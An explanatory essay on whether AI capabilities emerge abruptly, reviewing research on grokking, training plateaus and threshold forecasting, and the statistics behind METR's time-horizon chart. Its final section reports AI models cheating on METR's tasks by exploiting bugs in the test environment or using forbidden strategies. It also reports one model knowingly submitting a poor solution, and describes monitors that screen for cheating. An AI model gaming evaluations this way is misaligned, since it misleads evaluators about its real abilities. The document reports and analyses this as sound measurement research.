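*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar change in a small transformer, on a task where the correct label was always one of two in the prompt. The network first learned to choose randomly between those two instead of among all five labels, which should raise its accuracy from 20% to about 50%. Then, as induction heads formed in the second layer, the loss suddenly fell to nearly zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection between the first layer's heads and the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, which confirmed that the second-layer heads were mainly responsible for the network's accuracy.

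In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later in training. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the original demonstrations by Power and colleagues in 2022 used small algorithmic datasets and networks large enough to memorize them. The networks could therefore fit all the training examples long before they learned the underlying rule.

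Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 plus 50 is 37. They found that the trained network converts each number into an angle and adds the angles with trigonometric identities. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so sums of 113 or more wrap around correctly.

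Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it the network had built at each stage. The network first memorized the training examples, then gradually built the general algorithm alongside the memorized answers, and finally removed the memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, adds that accuracy on new examples jumps during the final stage, because the memorized answers interfere with the general algorithm until then. The sharp change in test results therefore follows a long period of continuous change inside the network. But Nanda and colleagues knew what to measure only because they had reverse-engineered a network that already had the ability, which nobody can do for an ability that no model has yet.

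### Smooth averages made of abrupt steps

Loss can fall smoothly even if a network learns each skill abruptly. In 2023 Michaud and colleagues proposed that predicting text consists of many separate subtasks, which they called quanta, and that larger networks do better because they learn more of them. Schaeffer and colleagues note that this hypothesis could also explain emergent abilities, because a task may require several quanta and a model can't do it until it has learned them all.

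A simplified example shows how averaging hides the steps. Suppose a model learns skills one at a time, starting with the most common, and that lacking the kth most common skill adds 1/k² to its loss. After 10 skills, the remaining loss is about 0.095. After 100 it is about 0.01, and after 1,000 about 0.001. On a chart with logarithmic axes, these points lie almost on a straight line, even though the model learned each skill in a single step. Some task may require the thousandth skill, although learning it lowers the loss by only a millionth.

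Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, observed such steps in a small transformer. Its input was 16 binary digits, and each of its 16 outputs depended on whether the sum of three particular inputs was odd. The total loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the network learned which inputs determine one of the outputs. When the researchers biased the network's attention towards the correct inputs from the start, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. This suggests the plateaus came from the difficulty of finding the right inputs.

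They found similar behaviour in Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, each trained ten times from different random starting points. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two saved versions of the model. Larger models learned the task earlier on average. All twenty models at the two largest sizes learned it, but some small ones never did.

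To test what caused the jump, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the saved version of the model just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the gain, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were the missing part. It brought the ability forward by a small amount at most, though, because the saved versions were usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The researchers also tested single prompts, because the ability emerged at slightly different times for different prompts and averaging over many of them would blur the jump.

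There is less evidence from larger models. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have found grokking in large-scale language-model training, with different abilities emerging at different times. This staggered timing would keep the average smooth, as Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis requires.

### Differences between training runs

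Two networks of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in whether they acquire an ability. A number called the seed determines the random values training starts from and, usually, the order of the data. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. On a similar counting task, scores rose smoothly with model size for one seed and jumped for another.

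The results suggest that both sides of the earlier dispute were partly right. The share of runs that succeeded rose mostly gradually with model size, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. There was also a minimum size for adding the longer numbers, which was three layers in one series of models and two attention heads per layer in another. No run succeeded below that size, and a group of runs succeeded as soon as models reached it. Most runs at the minimum size still failed, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have placed the threshold too high.

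Suppose the chance of success rises in equal steps across five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model per size still has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success, and that switch could appear at any of four places. Averaging over many runs can also mislead, since the average accuracy may be 50% when no individual run is near 50%.

To check whether an all-or-nothing score had created the two groups, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous measure, the model's highest loss on any single token of the answer. The groups remained. They then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Because training many models from scratch would have taken too much compute, they reset the model's last attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and retrained it each time on news text mixed with MMLU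 questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs scored near zero. Above 20%, every run did roughly as well as guessing or better. At 10%, the runs split into two groups, whether scored by accuracy or by a continuous measure. With a model three times as large, 10% was enough for every run.

Developers of frontier models can't afford to repeat a full training run dozens of times. If one model has an ability that its predecessor lacked, the difference could come from scale, a change in training or luck, and outsiders are unlikely to know which. In these experiments, larger models acquired a given ability more reliably, so luck probably matters little for well-established abilities. It should matter most for abilities that the newest models can only just learn, which evaluators also watch most closely.

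### Plateaus in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence so far comes from training models to predict text. Developers then improve their agents with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. If only complete solutions earn a reward and no attempt succeeds, common training methods that compare attempts have no differences to learn from. An ability could therefore stay near zero for a long time, then improve quickly after the first successes.

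*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with DELTA, a set of computer-generated programming problems. Some are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The researchers invented a programming language for these problems, so that no model could have seen solutions in training. In one group of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, solved none of these even with 128 attempts at each.

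An all-or-nothing reward produced no improvement. Sun and colleagues then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. The partial score rose for about 100 steps, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. When they then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step used 768 attempts, so the plateau lasted roughly 350,000 attempts.

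A model can be improving even while its success rate appears stuck below 1%. Suppose the success rate starts at 0.01% and the odds of success double every 50 training steps. The model then takes about 330 steps to reach 1% and another 330 to reach 50%. The first 330 steps look flat on an ordinary chart, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout. Counting the rare successes would show whether the ability was growing or still absent.

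The results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. On a harder group of Manufactoria problems, partial credit never led to a complete solution. For the colour-sequence problems, practice on other pattern-matching problems could replace the partial credit, but practice on number problems of similar difficulty could not. Reusing earlier successes in training made the jump come sooner. A small change in the training recipe could therefore take a model across a threshold without making it larger.

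In another DELTA experiment, the model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% after roughly 200 steps. It also went from solving almost none to solving 60–70% of the problems in several sets that combined skills in new ways, but it stayed near zero on problems with qualitatively different kinds of motion. So one jump in training can raise scores on several related tests at once.

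*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a mathematical account closer to METR's concern with long tasks. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check. In the model it analyses, a system trains on tasks of several lengths and masters the short ones first. If the next length is much greater, a long period of almost no reward follows, and then a rapid rise to mastery. During this plateau, training on the short tasks keeps improving the system's internal features, even though its scores on those tasks have stopped rising. Since the theorem concerns large gaps in difficulty, adding tasks of intermediate length might shorten or remove the plateaus.

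### From small models to frontier agents

None of these experiments trained an agent like the ones METR tests. The Pythia models are tiny by current standards, and the DELTA model is small. The tasks were also chosen or built so that one missing component could keep the score near zero. Debugging a large program, by contrast, takes many skills, and an agent that lacks one may find another way to do it. The experiments show that abrupt learning is possible, but they don't show how often it happens in frontier models or how large its effects are.

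A steady rise in METR's time horizon does not show that each underlying ability grows steadily, because small jumps on different tasks average out. Nor does a jump in the horizon show that a single ability appeared suddenly, since outsiders usually see only the finished models, and developers may add many separate skills between releases. The horizon jumps only if many tasks become solvable together. A general skill, such as noticing and repairing mistakes, might cause this. The bouncing-ball experiment is a small example of gains that spread, though its new skills did not carry over to every kind of problem.

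### Attempts to see a threshold coming

The most direct method is to measure success rates while they are still tiny. At a success rate of one in 1,000, though, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That many attempts is practical for arithmetic but much less so for a task that takes an agent hours. Partial credit may then be the only feasible measure, but it helps only if progress on the parts leads to success on the whole, which it did not on DELTA's harder problems.

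Snell and colleagues tried to predict thresholds using only models that had not reached them. They fine-tuned small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. After fine-tuning, a model could often do a task on which it had scored no better than chance when it saw only a few examples in its prompt. Training on more examples moved the threshold further towards weaker models, and the researchers could measure how far it moved with different amounts of data.

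They describe a model's score as B + A × max(E − L, 0). Here L is the model's loss on ordinary text, B is the score at chance level, E is the threshold loss at which improvement begins, and A is the rate of improvement as loss falls below E. They found that E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D roughly as k(log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are constants estimated from the data. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the threshold for models that have not been fine-tuned.

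They fitted this formula to saved versions of a three-billion-parameter model and checked its predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true value on the loss scale. They then left out the stronger saved versions to see how early the method could predict the threshold. On MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it gave useful predictions from models with about a quarter of the necessary training compute. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, it needed models with about half. The GSM8K result was uneven, with one failed prediction between two successful ones.

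A fourfold lead in compute is shorter than some of the jumps that started the dispute. On Word in Context, the PaLM model that succeeded used about eight times as much compute as the GPT-3 model that failed. Snell and colleagues compare their result with OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, which extrapolated across about a 1,000-fold increase in compute. But those predictions were about abilities that smaller models already had to some extent.

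Snell and colleagues also made one forecast for a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of its problems, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16%. Using their method, they predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this prediction on.

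The method still has little track record. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that researchers could not yet tell whether new prediction methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast, and that they still disagreed about how unpredictable such jumps are. The work on seeds suggests that forecasters may also have to estimate how likely a particular training run is to acquire an ability, in addition to the model size at which the ability becomes possible.

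This method is harder to apply to agents than to exam questions. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may be less effective when an agent has to combine many skills. Their models also differed only in size and in the amount of text they had trained on, so a single loss figure described them well. It describes agents that gained part of their ability through reinforcement learning much less well, because two agents built on the same language model would have the same pre-training loss even if only one had made the kind of jump seen in DELTA.

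## How scores become time horizons, and where the conversion creates or hides jumps

When a model abruptly acquires an ability in training, METR's chart reflects it only through extra passes on particular tasks. METR fits a curve to each system's passes and failures to convert them into hours. This conversion can exaggerate a small improvement, hide a large one, or make a jump appear in a different model from the one where it occurred.

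### From success rates to hours

METR introduced the method in 2025. It is a logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. A system that passes 80% of its attempts has odds of 4 to 1, and one that passes half has odds of 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero at a success rate of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. METR assumes that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

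where p is the system's success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes. The constant α is higher for more capable systems, and the slope β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time t doubles. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α / β.

If a system passes 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks, its log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −1.39 over four doublings of task length, so β is 0.69. That makes α 4.79 and the horizon 120 minutes. A slope of 0.69 means the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles.

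| Human time | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Success rate | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

Real success rates don't lie on a neat curve, so METR chooses the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, fitting each system separately. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a note by the statistician Alexander Barry, METR also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a task in a family of its own. A breakthrough on one kind of problem therefore moves the horizon less than the number of newly solved tasks would suggest.

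A curve with two adjustable numbers can't follow an irregular pattern of successes. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours. That suggests a horizon of more than an hour, but METR estimated 59 minutes because the model failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The same post notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours. The horizons of frontier models moved through that range in 2025. A successor that solved a few of the two-to-four-hour tasks would have had a longer horizon even if it did no better on one-hour tasks.

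### Raw scores and horizons

By one commentator's figures, OpenAI's o3 scored about 66% across METR's original suite, GPT-5 scored 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75%. METR's time horizons for the same models were 94, 138 and 289 minutes. A gain of nine percentage points corresponded to a threefold increase in time horizon, so someone who looked only at the scores might have thought progress was slow in 2025.

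A nine-point difference in average score corresponds to a trebling of the horizon because the tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, which is nearly 17 doublings. If the tasks were spaced evenly across those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would add about one seventeenth, or six percentage points, to the average score. Nine points would then correspond to one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.8. METR's tasks are less evenly spaced, but the estimate is close to the actual trebling.

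Raw scores depend on how many easy tasks the suite contains, so they are no more natural a scale than horizons. Removing the 66 single-step tasks would lower every modern system's score and widen the gaps between systems, but Barry found that it changes the horizons by less than 10%.

In the middle of the range, equal gains in score multiply the time horizon by about the same factor. If each model scored six points more than the last, the horizon would double each time, with no jump. Near the top, the same gain multiplies the horizon by more. Once a system passes half of the longest tasks, each further doubling of its horizon adds only about three points, because fewer failures remain to turn into passes. Two successive gains of six points could then appear as a doubling followed by a quadrupling.

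### How a new set of tasks moved a jump

METR changed its task suite in January 2026 and estimated time horizons for several models on both versions, which allows a direct test. The horizons below, in minutes, come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| | Original suite | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |
| Gain from o3 to GPT-5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
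| Gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |

Opus 4.5 looked like the larger advance on the original suite, but GPT-5 did on TH1.1. The models had not changed, and METR attributes only a small part of the differences to the new testing software it adopted at the same time. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

On the original suite, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and the November 2023 version had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, an apparent gain of 57% in eight months. On TH1.1, their horizons were 3.5 and 3.6 minutes. The intervals around all these estimates are wide enough to allow for changes like these between suites, so a 1.5-fold or twofold increase between neighbouring models is weak evidence of whether progress was sudden.

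### Where longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used two new statistical models to reanalyse the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

Their first model replaces log₂ t in METR's formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline can never fall, so longer tasks may be equally hard but not easier. All 26 systems share the same spline, so it converts human time to difficulty for AI in the same way for each. METR had already tried flexible curves but fitted a separate one to each system, which leaves far less data for each curve.

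The second is an item-response model, a type of model that statisticians developed for school exams. It estimates every test taker's ability and every question's difficulty together, because a correct answer is stronger evidence of ability when few others get the question right. In Nguyen and Fithian's version, a task's difficulty has three components. The spline gives the typical difficulty of tasks that take humans that long, and the other two allow a family of tasks, or a single task, to be unusually hard or easy.

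Their item-response model also accounts for how repeated runs of one system on one task tend to end the same way. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs should have been all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Extra runs on the same task therefore add less information than independent runs would.

To test the models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four and had it predict the results on the fifth. They scored the predictions in 12 ways. Both of their models scored better on all 12 than a version of METR's formula with a common slope, which scored better than METR's usual formula on 11. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems the difference was too small to be certain, so the evidence comes from all 26 systems together.

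The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. In the flat range, a small gain in ability can lengthen the horizon a lot. Suppose a system passes 52% of 2-minute tasks and 47% of 30-minute tasks, and its success rate falls evenly with each doubling of task length in between. Its 50% horizon is about 6 minutes. If its successor does three percentage points better at every length, the horizon becomes 30 minutes, five times as long. In the earlier example, where the odds halve with every doubling, the same three points would lengthen a two-hour horizon by only a quarter of an hour.

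This mainly changes how to interpret the gains of 2023 and 2024. Lee gives horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in December 2024. All of that tenfold increase except the last 10 minutes lies in the flat range. That increase was much easier to achieve than the one from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which lies entirely outside the range. GPT-4's advance over GPT-3.5, from 30 seconds to about 4 minutes, loses less of its importance because two of its three doublings were below the 2-minute mark. The flat range may also help explain the results for the two GPT-4 versions, since small differences between sets of tasks would shift horizons more there than elsewhere.

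o1 may still have been a large improvement. METR's formula uses a straight line across the flat range, so its published horizons rise more evenly there than the true ones would. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of each system's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart is therefore probably a good guide to how much the systems improved between GPT-4 and o1, but a worse guide to which task lengths they became able to complete.

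For the strongest systems, the old and new success curves are almost the same, so the flat range can't explain the long horizons of 2026. Nguyen and Fithian also don't challenge the exponential trend. None of the statistical models uses release dates, so the trend in the results isn't built into the formula.

### Whether human time measures difficulty at all

Some critics reject the graph's vertical axis, which measures a problem's difficulty by the time people need to solve it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Davis consider this premise flawed, though they praise the quality of METR's problems, one of which has a 3,000-word specification for payment-processing software that took experts almost 24 hours. If they are right, a jump in the horizon might only mean that a system had mastered some tasks that people do slowly.

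The results on METR's suite partly answer this objection. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time strongly predicts difficulty for AI over the whole range of task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. They also note that METR found a low correlation on tasks that involve understanding video. Barry himself calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty. So the objection is weak for software tasks in general, but strong within particular ranges of task length and for other kinds of work.

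Tasks of equal length still vary greatly in difficulty. Moss's reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also uses an item-response model. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. If difficulty follows a bell curve, about one task in six is at least that much harder than average for its length. With this much variation, the average difficulty of five tasks would typically be off by the equivalent of a factor of two in length, even if METR knew their human times exactly. A model that happened to suit a few long tasks could therefore appear to jump ahead.

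Part of this variation may come from errors in the human times. In reply to Moss, a statistician who works with METR suggested that Moss had overstated the spread by including tasks for which METR has only estimated times.

The choice of method can also shift a whole series up or down without changing its slope. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task was 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. But his two definitions of an 80% horizon gave trends with the same slope at different levels. A false jump would appear only if someone combined figures from different methods in one series. Moss also tried four shapes for how ability grows over time, from steady to accelerating to levelling off, and they fit the TH1.1 data about equally well.

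Witkin objects mainly to the small sample of people and to the tasks, which he considers unrealistic. He cites differences from real work that METR itself listed: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. If developers improved their models mainly on work that a program can check, the horizon could jump while performance on ordinary work rose slowly.

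METR accepts much of this. According to its page of current measurements, agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR also lists as a limitation that doubling the horizon doesn't double how much work people can automate, because an agent that needs help half as often probably fails in more complicated ways. A jump in METR's horizon is therefore evidence of a jump on clearly defined, checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence of a jump on other tasks.

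### The ceiling

Only 5 of TH1.1's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30. METR can estimate a system's horizon well only if the suite has both tasks that the system mostly passes and tasks that it mostly fails. By early 2026, the suite had few tasks that the strongest systems mostly failed.

METR's confidence intervals show the effect. To calculate them, METR draws a random sample of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts, allowing repeats at each stage. It fits the curve to this sample, and does this many times. If a sample contains few of a strong system's failures on long tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% at a length far beyond the suite's longest task. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of METR's longest task. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or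 removing a single task might have changed the model's first estimate, about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20.

When models approach the ceiling of an ordinary test, progress seems to stop. On MMLU, the best models' scores have stayed between 88% and 93% since 2024, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores much higher than that are impossible without cheating. METR's estimate instead becomes erratic near the ceiling, so the same shortage of hard questions can look like a leap in ability.

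Adding long tasks to the suite makes time horizon estimates more precise, but the uncertainty can widen again when a stronger system is tested. On the original suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate. This ratio fell to 2.3 after METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 soon after this change, in February 2026, and the upper end of its interval was more than five times its estimate.

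In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder. That interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two ranges are compatible with both almost no progress between the models and a several-fold gain. Comparing the models task by task would narrow this down, since both face the same tasks, but the suite would still lack the hard tasks it is missing. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* described a weekend of excitement on X over the result, including talk of a take-off.

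A ceiling can also hide a jump. On the invented slope used earlier, where the odds of success halve with every doubling of task length, a system with a 40-hour horizon would pass 71% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a 200-hour horizon would pass 93%. On five tasks of that length, the first would average about 3.6 successes and the second about 4.6. A fivefold jump in the horizon would therefore add about one success, which METR could not distinguish from luck.

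### The correction of March 2026

Because the suite provides so little information about the longest tasks, the estimate for a strong system depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, β. A system that passes 80% of two-hour tasks and has attempted few longer ones would have a horizon of 8 hours if β is 0.69, but nearly 14 hours if the slope is a shallower 0.5.

METR's curves had been too shallow because the fit included a penalty on large values of β. Such penalties, called regularization, are commonly used to keep a formula from following random noise too closely. This one raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and tended to lower those of weak ones, which exaggerated the distance between them. METR removed it on 3 March 2026, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older ones less. At a doubling time of four months, 20% equals less than six weeks of progress.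 The mistake therefore had little effect on the long-run trend, but it made the latest gain look somewhat more sudden.

For Opus 4.6, the estimate fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Before the correction, akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, had compared the higher figure with 394 minutes for GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier, calculated a doubling time of 49 days and inferred that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in architecture or training. If GPT-5.2's figure stays at 394 minutes, the corrected estimate implies a doubling time of 65 days. On METR's private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, which would imply a doubling time of more than 14 months. Ordinary choices of method change the doubling time too much for two neighbouring points to support an inference about a breakthrough.

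### Other ways to fit the same results

Barry also tried fitting all systems with one shared slope. He repeatedly left out a family of tasks, refitted the curves and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope made the best predictions on both measures he used, which suggests that METR's separate slopes partly reflect noise. Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that a shared slope predicts better. The table shows how this and other changes affect Opus 4.6's time horizon. The figure for the shared slope is calculated from Barry's noise-adjusted estimate and the percentage change he gives.

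| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published estimate | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction of March 2026 | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| One slope for all systems | about 8.4 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

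All of these values lie within METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours, and every change to the corrected method lowers the estimate. The shared slope is the best candidate to replace METR's usual method, because it did better on tasks left out of the fit. The changes generally affect other models less, because their horizons are further from the length of the suite's longest tasks. Much of Opus 4.6's apparent lead over earlier models could therefore come from the fit, though it still looks like an improvement under most of these methods.

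The adjustment for errors in task lengths is the most speculative. METR's expert estimates are noisier than its timed attempts, and Barry calculated that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. When estimates are this noisy, the tasks listed as longest are probably ranked that high partly because someone overestimated them, so systems that pass them get too much credit.

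Barry estimated how much errors in the task lengths inflate the horizons by adding more random error, measuring how much the horizons grew, and extrapolating back to a suite without error. The errors had little influence on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, removing them might cut the estimate by 25–40%, though he stressed that the true effect could be far smaller or larger. Because the errors matter only for the newest systems, they could make progress appear to accelerate when it has not.

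When Barry counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, recent horizons fell by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. He concluded that the long horizons did not result from gross overestimates of how long those tasks take.

### Beyond 30 hours

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This result is based on the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026. The lengths of the new tasks are estimates, as Newsroom America reports, and measuring them would be difficult. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one timed attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs.

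The relation between human time and difficulty for AI may also flatten or steepen for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason to expect it to stay roughly straight beyond a day, and that a straight-line fit would not reveal a change. If week-long tasks are hardly harder for AI than day-long ones, a small gain in ability could move the horizon from a day to a week, but if they are much harder, a large gain might barely move it. Plotting each new task's difficulty for AI against its human time, as Nguyen and Fithian did for the old suite, would show how the relation changes.

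## How test conditions, cheating and targeted training shift the measured horizon

A longer horizon is evidence of a better model only if the test has stayed the same. Before fitting a curve, METR's staff decide which tasks to include in the suite, which scaffold the model works in, how many tokens it may use and which runs count as cheating. Changing any of these can lengthen or shorten the measured horizon even if the model stays the same.

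### Cheating

METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The model's measured horizon depended mostly on how METR counted the runs with cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
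|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress.

If a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can make the measured horizon too short, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Discarding such runs left METR without any data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

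METR considers none of the three values robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may well be right, but it is circular to use the trend as evidence that Sol didn't depart from it.

The choice of rule matters more as systems improve, because strong systems have few failures that don't involve cheating. The table below shows two invented systems that each cheat on 20% of eight-hour tasks. As in the earlier examples, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles.

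| Result on eight-hour tasks | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% solved, 20% cheated, 30% failed | 8 hours | 13 hours | 19 hours |
| 70% solved, 20% cheated, 10% failed | 19 hours | 56 hours | 72 hours |

Changing how cheating is scored multiplies the weaker system's horizon by up to 2.3 and the stronger system's by up to 3.9, even though both cheat equally often. The gap grows further if stronger systems also find more flaws in the tests.

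Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and Sol, fit this pattern. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports that GPT-5.4 has a horizon of 5.7 hours under METR's standard rule and 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The article is AI-generated, so its figures need confirmation. If they are correct, Sol's horizon is twice as long as GPT-5.4's under the standard rule and more than 20 times as long if cheating counts.

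METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task's instructions can influence how often a model cheats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its researchers had also improved the automated monitors that look for cheating. If the improved monitors screen only new models, those models lose successes that older ones were allowed to keep, which could hide a real jump in capability. A model that cheats in ways the monitors miss would instead appear to improve more than it had. To rule out both errors, a tester can screen the old and new runs with the same monitor and publish the horizon under each rule, as METR did for Sol.

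### Scaffolds

Some critics think METR's chart misses gains that come from better scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent change in what AI can do in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools. Many people described the joint release of Claude Opus 4.5 and a major Claude Code update as a step change. The post claims that METR never tests models in these tools and so can't measure their effect.

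METR has tested the commercial tools Claude Code and Codex several times, and in February 2026 it published a comparison of them with its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, on its new task suite (METR, 2026). ReAct, the simplest, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, other copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, while Claude Code can start additional agents to search through code or plan. Both commercial tools have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, and each company has optimized its tool for its own models.

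To compare the scaffolds, METR recalculated the horizons on many random samples of the results. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The transcripts suggest why the commercial tools had no advantage. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed its final report to a user who did not exist and offered to do further work. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. People usually supervise these tools and can correct such mistakes, but METR's tasks allow no human input. A Claude Code update could therefore have seemed like a big improvement to programmers without changing what the model could do alone.

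The comparison covers only two models, and the METR researcher who ran it described the adapted versions of Claude Code and Codex as unpolished. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do much better in Codex, though the researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon.

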